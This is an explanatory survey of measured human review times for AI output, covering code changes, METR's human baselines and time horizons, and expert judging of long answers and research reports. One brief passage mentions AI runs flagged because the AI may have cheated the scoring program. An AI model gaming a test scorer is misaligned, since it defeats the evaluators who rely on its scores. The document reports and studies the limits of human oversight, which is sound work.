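# How long human review takes: measured times for long documents, code changes and agent runs

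## What is timed, and how the times can be compared

Human review of AI output means reading, checking and judging what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. A chatbot's answer of a few hundred words takes a minute or two to read. AI systems now also produce 5,000-word reports, 500-line code changes, and 60,000-token records of agent runs (attempts at a task in which the system takes many steps by itself). A token is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. How many minutes does a person need to judge a report, code change or agent record of this size?

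How long review takes has become a pressing question because reviewers' hours do not grow with the amount of work to be reviewed. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) reported in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average human-submitted change at the company grew by 105.9% in lines of code in a year and that each developer submitted 51% more changes, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

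Length alone does not determine how long a review takes. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in research, argues that the time needed to evaluate a contribution depends on how novel it is, what evidence is available, how expert the researcher is and how much depends on the result. Published review times also differ because studies time different things.

### Three kinds of time

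Suppose a developer has an AI system write a 500-line code change. On Monday at 10:00, the developer submits it as a pull request, which colleagues review before anyone merges the change into the code base. A colleague opens it at 15:00, reads for 20 minutes and asks for a correction. The correction arrives the next morning, and the colleague reads for another 10 minutes and approves the change at 11:00.

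The active review time, which the colleague spent reading, checking and deciding, is 30 minutes. The elapsed review time, from submission to decision, is 25 hours. The completion time is how long a skilled person would need to write the change unaided. It can't be determined from this history, so someone has to estimate it or time a person doing the task (a human baseline). This example assumes six hours. If a second colleague had also read the change for 15 minutes, the review would have taken 45 person-minutes, but the elapsed time might not have changed.

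Meta records several of these times for every code change. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at the company of showing AI-written fixes next to reviewers' comments. The time reviewers spent looking at a change ("eyeball time") rose by 6.7%, and the time a change spent waiting for review or under review rose by 5.5%. The full time from publication to closing rose by 3.0%, which was not statistically significant. Reviewers were checking the AI's fixes, and anyone measuring only the full time might have missed this extra work. A second trial, which collapsed the fixes in the reviewers' view, found no significant increase in any of these times.

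Active and elapsed times often differ by a factor of fifty or more. *Predicting Developers’ Negative Feelings about Code Review* (Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2020) put the median active reviewing time at Google at four minutes per change, added up over all the change's reviewers. Meta (2022) gave the median time its changes waited on reviewers in early 2021 as "only a few hours". The two companies have different habits, but that would not explain a gap this large.

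Another weakness of elapsed time is that researchers stop the clock at different events. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026), a study of the Firefox browser's code, lists the first response, the acceptance and the merge. It uses acceptance because delays between acceptance and merge can have causes outside the reviewers' control. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 29% to 63% of a review's lifetime passes after acceptance, while the change waits to be merged.

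A very short elapsed time may mean that nobody looked at the work. In the data behind *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of the merged pull requests from AI agents were merged within six minutes of being created. Merged pull requests that received a review or a comment, possibly from a bot, took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

### Four jobs called review

The word "review" covers at least four jobs. A person choosing the better of two outputs can stop at the first decisive difference. A person deciding whether to accept one output can reject it after finding a single serious fault, but needs longer to accept it with any confidence. Finding every error has no natural end, because the reviewer can't tell whether any remain. Fixing the errors takes more time the more there is wrong, and at the extreme means redoing the task.

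*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show how much reviews of the same draft can differ. Two analysts receive the same AI draft of a one-page financial brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Both would say they had reviewed the draft, but the second has passed on both errors, which someone else will have to find.

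Times can be properly compared in machine translation, because researchers there have judged the same texts under several sets of instructions. In the simplest method, annotators give only an overall score, while in the most detailed, trained experts mark each error, classify it and rate its severity. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, estimate that the most detailed method can cost up to about ten times as much per passage, though part of that is the experts' higher pay. They tested an intermediate method, in which annotators mark errors as minor or major and then give a score. It took less time than the full classification and ranked the translation systems about as well.

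In the third job, telling people to find every error evidently does not determine how hard they look. Professionals in an earlier campaign, which used the heaviest instructions, marked 3.37 errors per passage. Kocmi and colleagues repeated the exercise on the same translations with other professionals, who marked 0.53.

### How the minutes are measured

The easiest method is to ask reviewers how long they spend. In a survey reported in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), the median estimate from 100 respondents was about three hours of code review a week, and the middle half of estimates fell between two and six hours. But people are poor judges of their own working time. Lijo points to a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers misjudged the effect of AI tools on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Self-reports can give a rough idea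 of weekly load but are a weak basis for estimating minutes per item.

A timer in the review tool measures review time without relying on reviewers' memory. Meta's eyeball time, for example, is the time reviewers spend on a change's review page. A simple page timer includes time when the reviewer is on the phone and misses time spent running the code or reading documentation elsewhere, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

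Activity logs are meant to capture work done outside the page. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, by Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, describes InSession, a system built at Google. It records every click or save in dozens of tools as a time-stamped event. It joins one developer's events into a session if they are on the same day, are within ten minutes of each other and do not belong to different tasks. The session lasts from its first event to its last. The measured review time can therefore include a nine-minute break between two clicks, but it excludes twelve minutes of thinking without a click.

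The team checked the logs against one-day diaries kept by 25 engineers. On a scale from −1 (perfect disagreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), reviewing scored 0.81, which is good for a measure of this kind and close to the 0.84 for email. But the measured time depends on which events the system records. When the team added events for a review window gaining or losing focus, measured review time rose by about two hours per engineer per week, which is two thirds of the weekly median in the *Quo Vadis* survey.

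Where nobody timed individual items, one can estimate the average time per item by dividing total hours by the number of items. Maddila and colleagues report that an average of seven contract workers spent 14 weeks judging pairs of review comments and code fixes, and that the collection grew from about 2,500 pairs to 18,000. If each worked 40 hours a week on nothing else, that is 3,920 hours for 15,500 pairs, or about 15 minutes a pair. The 40 hours are a guess, and the estimate would be too high if they included training, meetings or breaks, or if the workers also examined pairs that they threw out. In an earlier round, experts went through about 5,000 pairs and kept 2,900, so dividing by the kept pairs alone would have overstated the time per pair by about 70%. The method also doesn't show how much the time varied between pairs.

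### Which average

The spread matters a great deal because review times are heavily skewed, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. Google's active reviewing times were 14 seconds at the 10th percentile, four minutes at the median and 48 minutes at the 90th percentile. Elapsed times are also skewed. In vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) found a recent median of 1.04 days from opening to merge and a 90th percentile of 16.8 days.

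Take five invented reviews lasting 2, 4, 4, 16 and 64 minutes.

| Summary | How to get it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | add the times, divide by five | 18 minutes |
| Median | take the middle time | 4 minutes |
| Geometric mean | multiply the times, take the fifth root | 8 minutes |

All three averages are correct. A manager who has to staff a hundred such reviews needs the arithmetic mean, which gives 30 hours; the median would give under seven. The median describes an ordinary review, however long the longest one takes. If the longest review had taken 128 minutes, the median would still be 4, while the arithmetic mean would rise to about 31 and the geometric mean to only about 9. The geometric mean is the natural summary when differences are proportional. In simulations based on 61 usability tasks, Sauro and Lewis found that for small samples it also estimated the centre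 of the population with 13% less error than the sample median.

The choice of average can change a finding. Lijo re-analysed METR's trial of 246 programming tasks and found a slowdown from AI tools of 19% with geometric means and 24% with arithmetic means. He also constructed a case in which one mean shows a slowdown and the other a speedup, because the tool slows the typical task but speeds up the long ones. A review time quoted as "the average" is therefore suspect until the reader knows which average it is.

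### Length elasticity and the review ratio

A useful formula for how review time grows with length is T = aL^b, where T is the time, L is the length, and a and b are constants. The exponent b is the length elasticity. If b is 1, doubling the length doubles the time. Two reviews are enough to calculate b, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their times divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. If a 100-line change takes 10 minutes and a 400-line change takes 25, then b = ln(2.5)/ln(4) ≈ 0.66, and doubling the length multiplies the time by about 1.6.

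b could plausibly be below or above 1. Opening a change and learning its purpose takes some time even when the change is short, which pushes b down. *DeputyDev* (2025), an account of a company's own AI review assistant, notes that this fixed time raises the time per line most for small pull requests. Cross-checking pushes b up, because ten sections of a report form 45 pairs that might contradict each other, and twenty form 190. A low b can also mean that reviewers skim long outputs, in which case part of the apparent time saving comes from less careful review.

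The power law is risky to use beyond the lengths that were timed. The two invented reviews above also fit a fixed five minutes plus three seconds a line. For a change of 1,600 lines, that gives 85 minutes, while the power law gives about 63.

The review ratio is active review time divided by completion time for the same task. For Monday's pull request, it is 30 minutes divided by 360, or about 8%. The ratio will be too high if review time includes making repairs, which is part of the work itself, and too low if the completion time comes from someone new to the code, who is likely to be slower.

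### The floor set by reading speed

For prose, reading speed gives a lower bound on review time. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. At the average rate, a 5,000-word report takes 21 minutes to read once, and most adults would take between 17 and 29 minutes.

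This is a minimum for careful checking, because people in the studies read for comprehension or for fun; Brysbaert left out proofreading and studying for facts. The participants were also mostly university students, who probably read faster than the general population. In an older scheme that Brysbaert reviews, the reading researcher Ronald Carver put learning a text well enough to pass a multiple-choice test at 200 words a minute, and memorising it at 138. At those rates the report would take 25 or 36 minutes, without opening any sources. Carver put skimming at 450 words a minute and scanning for particular words at 650. A person who approves the report after six minutes has either gone through it at over 800 words a minute or not read all of it.

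Brysbaert expected people to read faster in short tests than in long ones, because a fast pace is hard to sustain, but found no evidence that they do. Plain reading time is therefore roughly proportional to length (a length elasticity close to 1), and any departure from this in review must come from something other than the reading.

To estimate the reading time for an agent run, its tokens must first be converted to words. A common rule of thumb for English prose is 0.75 words per token, so 60,000 tokens are about 45,000 words, or three hours and nine minutes of uninterrupted reading at the average rate. Much of the record may be code, file listings and error messages, for which neither the conversion nor the reading rate was designed, and a reviewer will skip a good part of it. This method gives no minimum review time for the 500-line code change, because understanding one short line may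 mean reading three other files.

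## Time to do the task: human baselines in time-horizon studies

A skilled person might write one 500-line code change in an hour and need a week for another. Completion time captures some of this difference in difficulty. Any claim that review takes "a tenth of the time" can be no more accurate than the measurement of how long the work took.

METR has spent thousands of hours timing people doing software and research tasks, rather than reviewing work. It uses these times as a scale of task difficulty for AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026,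 *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The horizon measures human working time, not the AI's, and agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed, according to METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

A model fails about half its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% time horizon. A program detects these failures in METR's tests, but in ordinary use a person has to find them by reviewing work that might have taken a human more than a day.

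### How METR times people

The tasks come from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. It supplied 97 tasks to the 2025 paper, ranging from one minute to 30 hours long. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, such as making a training script run faster without changing what it does. SWAA (software atomic actions) has 66 single-step tasks that take a few seconds each, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.

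For HCAST, METR hires professionals in the relevant field, whom it calls baseliners. They have about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They know the field but have no background on the specific task. They work in the same computer environment as the AI agents and get the same instructions, along with any code, data and documentation the task provides. The instructions are usually between a sentence and a few paragraphs long. METR records the baseliners' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and throws out attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

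Baseliners earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. METR pays for at most eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues concede that this scheme also rewards guessing quickly, or giving up early on a task that is going badly, because the baseliner can then move on to a task with better expected earnings.

In RE-Bench, by contrast, everyone had a fixed eight hours, could use AI tools, and tried to get the best score possible. METR rates each of these tasks at eight hours and uses the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark for AI agents. The designers therefore chose the eight-hour figure, and people's performance affects only the pass mark. For the very short SWAA steps, METR staff used a web app whose clock started after they had read the general instructions. The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, which would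 make up most of the measured time for a two-second task.

For the other tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Baseline times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts AI success better than the arithmetic mean. Arithmetic means are the right ones for budgeting hours, and Thomas Kwa estimates in a January 2026 METR note on the limits of the method that they would be about 25% higher.

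### From times to a horizon

Each AI agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks. METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the size of its family, so that large families don't dominate the fit.

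The formula is easier to read as the odds of success, which are (h/t)^β. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 has odds of 4 to 1 (80%) on a 30-minute task and 1 to 4 (20%) on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The models in the 2025 paper had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

If every task really takes half as long as METR recorded, every time horizon halves, and every review ratio calculated from those task lengths doubles. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR is mainly interested in the trend, which can hold even if individual tasks are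 poorly timed. A review ratio uses the length of one particular task, so any error in that length carries over to the ratio.

Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. This may be partly because the human times include overheads. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

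The same change can make a task harder for humans and easier for AI. In a task that required finding a fact in a folder of research papers, Kwa and colleagues gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the hint about which report to look in. Human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, while the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original hint had led o1 to search for a phrase that wasn't in the report's name, and then to guess. Because reviewers are human, human completion time may well track the difficulty of review better than it tracks the difficulty for AI, but these experiments did not test that.

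### Where the measured times run out

The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours. Of these, 249 were SWAA attempts lasting seconds, so nearly all the hours went into 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or about four and a half hours per attempt. Only 286 of the 558 attempts (51%) succeeded. An appendix gives the same 286 successes out of about 460 HCAST attempts, which would make the success rate 62%. The paper used only part of HCAST. For the full collection of 189 tasks, its developers report 563 baselines totaling more than 1,500 hours, or about three attempts per task.

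In the 2025 paper, 21 of the 169 tasks (12%) had no usable human times, so researchers had to estimate their length. The suite has since grown to 228 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian put the share whose length experts estimated at 29%.

Measured human times are scarcest for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which announced a larger task suite in January 2026, increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five. The suite contains five RE-Bench tasks. If these are the same five, the suite has no task of eight hours or more that people worked on until they finished.

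A March 2026 METR analysis checked estimates of task length against tasks that people later completed under timed conditions. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Timing a single successful attempt is slightly more accurate, with 80% within a factor of about three. Under the same noise model, the average of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of 1.7. If someone spends 30 minutes reviewing the output of a task estimated at eight hours, the review ratio is about 6%. But if the estimate is off by a factor of four, the true length could be as short as two hours or as long as 32, which would make the ratio 25% or under 2%. About one estimate in five is off by more than that.

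The obvious remedy is to time more people on long tasks, but Kwa's note describes building tasks and collecting baselines as "super expensive". Kwa and colleagues use an engineer's rate of $143.61 an hour when comparing human and AI costs. At that rate, four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost about $23,000, and some would probably fail.

The suite's tasks, none longer than 30 hours, are now too short to measure the latest models well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated and calls for much longer tasks. Cotra noted that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

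METR has since turned to longer tasks. Its list of research includes early results from MirrorCode, a coding benchmark, in April 2026. AI agents completed MirrorCode tasks that METR describes as weeks-long, including reimplementing a 16,000-line code base. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) followed in November as a broader update. It adds open-ended tasks and tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The scale now includes longer tasks, but the human times for the longest ones still seem to be mostly estimates.

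### Attempts that drop out of the average

Even where METR has timed people, it counts only successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. For example, if five skilled people would need 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours to finish the same task, the geometric mean is eight hours. If pay stops at eight hours and the two slowest people quit, the geometric mean of the remaining three times is four hours. If the eight-hour person also gives up after an hour to try something that pays more, the mean falls to two hours and 50 minutes.

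Recording the two cut-off attempts as eight hours each would raise the mean of all five to 5.3 hours, which is still too low because both people needed longer. Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, does better by treating an unfinished attempt as evidence that the task takes more than the time spent so far. A median over all five attempts would also work here, because the third-fastest time is eight hours however long the last two would have taken. But the median requires more than half the people to finish, and on METR's longer tasks the success rate is often below 50%. Review timings have the same weakness whenever a study leaves out abandoned reviews.

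METR dropped the failed attempts because many were poor evidence of a task's length. Many people failed because they lacked the right expertise, or stopped for no clear reason, perhaps out of boredom. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for AI. It was about an hour and a half, although the baseliners could work for up to eight hours. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low and attribute much of the shortfall to the pay scheme.

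Still, failed human attempts carry some information. When ErnestScribbler accounted for them, AI horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Kwa agrees that survival analysis would lengthen the estimated task times.

Noise in the data has the opposite effect, because it tends to exaggerate the highest values. The METR analysis of March 2026 therefore concludes that the times for most of the longest tasks are probably overestimates. It suggests that correcting for the noise might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% is possible. A 30% reduction would roughly cancel the effect of the dropped failures, but the range is too wide to rely on that. The two errors also affect different tasks. Dropping failures shortens the times for tasks that people attempted, and affects estimated times only indirectly, where researchers based them on similar tasks with successful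 attempts.

METR thinks its times, if anything, overstate how long experts would take. It explains on its results page that baseliners have much less context than professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs. METR suggests reading a "two-hour task" as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

### What it is worth to know the code

The best evidence on how context affects task time comes from a small experiment in the 2025 paper. METR recorded how long the maintainers of one of its own code repositories took to resolve real issues (bug reports and requests for changes). Outside contractors from the baselining pool then tried some of the same issues, which gave four comparisons.

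| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference | Contractor's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | could merge as it was |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | needed changes before merging |
| 9-2 (slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | could merge as it was |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | could merge, with small flaws |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times longer, but the differences in minutes are more regular than the ratios. Every contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer, about 80 on average, whether the maintainer took five minutes or 20. This looks more like a fixed period of getting to know an unfamiliar code base than like working at a tenth of the speed. Contractors often had to learn about the repository's tools or techniques before they could start.

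If the extra time contractors need is fixed, it matters much more for short tasks than for long ones. A job that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a contractor about nine hours and 20 minutes, or 17% more. Four comparisons, three of them with a maintainer time of five minutes, are far too few to establish that the extra time is fixed. It may grow with the size of the job, since a bigger job probably requires knowing more of the code.

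A second check in the paper supports the same conclusion. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real issues from open-source projects, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors tried four issues estimated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, compared with the 3.9 minutes METR had derived from the estimates. The contractors took between two and three hours on two issues estimated at one to four hours, which is within the estimated range.

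For short tasks, the ratio of review time to completion time depends heavily on whose completion time is used. Three minutes of review is 60% of a maintainer's five-minute completion time but under 4% of a contractor's 81 minutes.

### Judging time

METR's main data contain no times for judging the work, because a program scores every task. Automatic scoring is a large part of why the method is affordable, but it limits the tasks METR can give people and models to those with a clear pass mark. When METR scored AI work as a whole instead of by algorithm, performance dropped substantially.

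The repository experiment is an exception. METR did not require those issues to be automatically checkable, so people scored the solutions as if they were reviewing pull requests, on a four-step scale from "needs a fundamental rewrite" to "merge as is". Contractors took an average of eight minutes per solution, and maintainers took 3.5 minutes. Solutions to easier issues generally took much less time to score, and every issue took less time to score than to resolve.

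Contractors took at least five times as long as maintainers to resolve an issue, but only 2.3 times as long to score a solution, so knowing the code sped up the work far more than the scoring. If the average scoring times held for the four issues in the table, the review ratio would be about 9% for contractors and 40% for maintainers. The maintainers' ratio is high because they could have done the work themselves quickly.

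Despite spending extra minutes, the contractors agreed with each other less than the maintainers did. Different contractors' scores for the same work had correlations of 50% to 60%, compared with 88% to 91% for maintainers.

People also review some runs at the end of METR's regular evaluations. Software and staff flag runs in which the AI may have cheated the scoring program, and several reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide the scores. An evaluation has about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks. This elapsed time includes restarts and repairs to broken tasks, so it can't be converted into minutes of review per run.

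## Judging long answers, reports and papers

Most of METR's tasks come with a test, so a program can score them. Written answers and reports rarely do, so researchers often pay people to read and judge them. Some have published how long this took, with times ranging from about two minutes for a pair of paragraphs to an hour and a half for three research reports. Length explains part of this range, but even among answers of a few hundred words or less, the times differ by a factor of ten or more.

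### Four timings for paragraph-length answers

Most published times come from long-form question answering, in which an AI system answers an open question in a paragraph or more. Many of the questions are from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as why almost all boats are white.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, asked volunteers, most of them computer science graduate students, to choose the better of two answers or call a tie. The volunteers could look things up on Wikipedia, and they reported spending two minutes per pair on average. Sample answers from the system under test averaged 187 words. Reading two of them once takes about 94 seconds at Brysbaert's average rate of 238 words a minute, which leaves about 26 seconds for everything else, including any lookups.

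Two minutes was enough for the volunteers to tell a good answer from a bad one. In one comparison, the human-written answer got 68% of the votes and the system's got 14%. The volunteers also compared two versions of the system, one working from relevant Wikipedia passages and the other from random ones. The votes split 40% to 33%, with 27% ties. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the system was ignoring the passages, and their counts of overlapping words support this. But the votes alone show only that the two versions' answers looked about equally good to people who often didn't know the subject and said they struggled to judge whether technical answers were correct.

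In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024) had ten judges compare pairs of answers using a reference answer that subject experts had approved. The judges had a background in the subject or had taken courses in it. They picked out the key points in the reference, looked for each point in both answers, and chose the answer that covered more of them, or called a tie. Each comparison took around seven minutes. In the English part of the collection, answers averaged 245 words and references 299, so reading all three texts would take about three minutes and 20 seconds.

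A fresh comparison could take more or less than seven minutes. Judges made four to six comparisons per question, so they had to study the reference only once. But they earned two dollars per question, or $2.90 to $4.30 an hour at seven minutes a comparison, which gave them a reason to hurry.

In *EXPERTQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), experts took an average of 13.83 minutes to review and correct an AI answer, although the answers averaged only 152 tokens, or roughly 114 words. The experts had formal training and at least three years' work experience in one of 32 fields. They wrote difficult questions from their own work and were shown AI answers with citations. They first rated the usefulness of the whole answer. For each sentence, they then judged whether it was true, whether it was relevant, whether it needed a citation, and whether the cited source supported it and was reliable.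 Finally, they corrected the sentence.

The longest times come from Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They hired 13 experts in seven fields, including law, biology and history, through a freelancing site. The experts chose the better of two answers, noted whether the choice was difficult, and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. They reported spending 15 to 30 minutes per question. Xu and colleagues took these reports into account when they set the fee of $3.25 per question, so the experts had some reason to round up.

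| Study | Judges | Task | Length of each answer | Time | How timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | volunteers, mostly computer science students | choose the better of two answers | about 187 words (system's answers) | 2 min a pair | self-report |
| Fan and colleagues | people who had studied the subject | compare two answers with a reference, point by point | about 245 words (English part) | about 7 min a pair | not stated |
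| Malaviya and colleagues | experts who wrote the questions | rate and correct every sentence and check its source | about 114 words | 13.8 min an answer | not stated |
| Xu and colleagues | hired experts | choose the better of two answers and write reasons | varied; human answers on history averaged 356 words | 15–30 min a pair | self-report |

The protocols for the students and Xu's experts look similar in the table, but the students spent about one minute on each answer and Xu's experts spent between 7.5 and 15. Malaviya's experts spent nearly 14 minutes on each answer, and the answers they reviewed were the shortest. The inspection rate was about 11,000 words per hour for the students, 4,200 for Fan's judges and 500 for Malaviya's experts.

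Some published figures are too ambiguous for such a table. In *MARCH*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2025) had five graduate-level annotators check 60 items, each with a one-sentence answer, and reported "approximately 10 hours of annotation effort". If this is the total for all five, each annotator spent about two minutes per item. If each annotator worked for ten hours, each spent about ten minutes per item, for a total of 50 person-minutes per item.

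### Where the minutes go

Reading is a small part of review time. A 114-word answer takes about half a minute to read once, and Malaviya's experts spent nearly 29 times that long on it.

Reviewers spend much of the remaining time judging the answer sentence by sentence. The average answer had 5.8 sentences. Each sentence needed five ratings and the whole answer needed one more, for a total of about 30 judgements. Dividing the 13.83 minutes evenly gives 28 seconds per judgement, or two minutes and 23 seconds per sentence. These times include rewriting, so checking alone must take somewhat less.

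Checking sources takes extra time, and how much depends on how the system presents them. Some of the systems showed the relevant passage next to the sentence, and the experts had to judge support from that passage alone. Others gave only a link, so the expert had to open the page, find the relevant part and compare it with the sentence. When GPT-4 supplied links from memory, many were broken, and more than 60% of the pages that did exist had unrelated content. A bad citation can easily take longer to check than a good one, because the reader has to keep looking until satisfied that the supporting passage isn't there.

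Xu and colleagues don't separate the time experts spend reading from the time they spend writing down their reasons. If an expert writes a 100-word justification at 20 words a minute, the writing takes five minutes, or between a sixth and a third of the reported time.

It is less clear how expertise affects review time. Knowing the subject ought to make each check faster, but it also gives the judge more to check. Xu and colleagues analysed 50 justifications by their experts and 50 by crowdworkers from an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. The experts based their choice on completeness 12 times and the crowdworkers six times; the crowdworkers more often cited brevity or specific detail. Someone who doesn't know why people go bald can notice that an answer rambles, but not that it leaves out genetics. The comparison is rough because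 the two groups judged different questions and the crowdworkers' justifications were optional.

The extra work did not make the judges agree. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the four fields where Xu and colleagues had more than one expert, kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. They argue that the experts valued different things, such as completeness over ease of understanding, rather than being careless. Fan's judges also reached about 0.65, in less than half the time. They had a reference answer that defined what a complete answer should contain, which probably saved time and reduced disagreement.

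One person can take almost four times as long as another to judge the same kind of text, even with the same instructions. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators read 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six dimensions. The researchers logged the time for every pair, and the median was 108 seconds for the fastest annotator and 418 seconds for the slowest.

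Two such stories take an average reader about 250 seconds. Even if the ratings took no time, the fastest annotator therefore got through them at more than 550 words a minute, above the 450 that Carver gave for skimming. The researchers attribute the speed to training in rapid literary analysis, and point out that the pace stayed steady, with no sign of rushing. A steady pace suggests that the annotator didn't tire or give up halfway, but it doesn't show that the reading was careful, because a person who skims every story also keeps a steady pace.

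The four question-answering studies used answers from older systems: a 2021 research model, text-davinci-002, GPT-4, Bing Chat, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. Krishna's volunteers complained about answers that repeated or contradicted themselves, which newer models produce much less often. But choosing between two good answers is harder than choosing between a good one and a bad one. Fan and colleagues used weaker models because they expected their judges to find answers from stronger ones, such as GPT-4o, harder to tell apart, which would make annotation more expensive. Comparing answers from today's models therefore probably takes longer than these studies measured, at least when judges look beyond style.

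### Research reports written by AI

Deep-research systems search the web or the scientific literature and write a report with citations. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a March 2026 paper on how to evaluate such reports, gives the best evidence on how instructions affect review time, because it timed experts from the same pool under two sets of instructions. The pool had five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics. In the simpler task, an expert read a question and three reports from different systems, then ranked the reports. This took 45 to 50 minutes on average, or 15 to 17 minutes per report.

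In the more detailed task, the expert first judged each report's relevance, its coverage of what a good answer should contain, and its citations, consulting the evidence the report provided. The expert then ranked the three reports as before. The detailed instructions nearly doubled the average time, to 90 minutes, or half an hour per report. At the experts' average pay of $31 an hour, the cost of one comparison rose from about $25 to $46.50.

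At the pace of Malaviya's experts, checking a 5,000-word report would take about ten hours. This is a crude extrapolation. It may be too high, because it includes time for corrections and because a reviewer has to open a source only once even if the report cites it many times. Checking sentence by sentence would also miss arguments that run across several pages. Still, the estimate is so far above half an hour that a reviewer who spends only that long must be leaving most of the claims unchecked.

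One compromise is to check a sample of claims. *DeepFact* (2026) had experts verify 40 important and risky claims from each report. At two minutes and 23 seconds each, 40 claims would take a little over an hour and a half.

The experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly, even though the conditions favoured them. They had PhD-level knowledge, and each had published at least one first-author paper in the field. They had written the research questions themselves and chose the three reports out of six that they felt most confident about. They knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay. The researchers conclude that expert verdicts on complex claims are unreliable when experts have limited time.

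The researchers selected claims that were likely to cause trouble, so the result is not an error rate for ordinary sentences. But Malaviya's experts had a similar problem with shorter answers. They marked just over half the claims as "definitely correct", and Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to be confident about facts in so little time. With two or three minutes per claim, reviewers may often form an opinion without establishing whether the claim is true.

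### Documents that nobody reads in full

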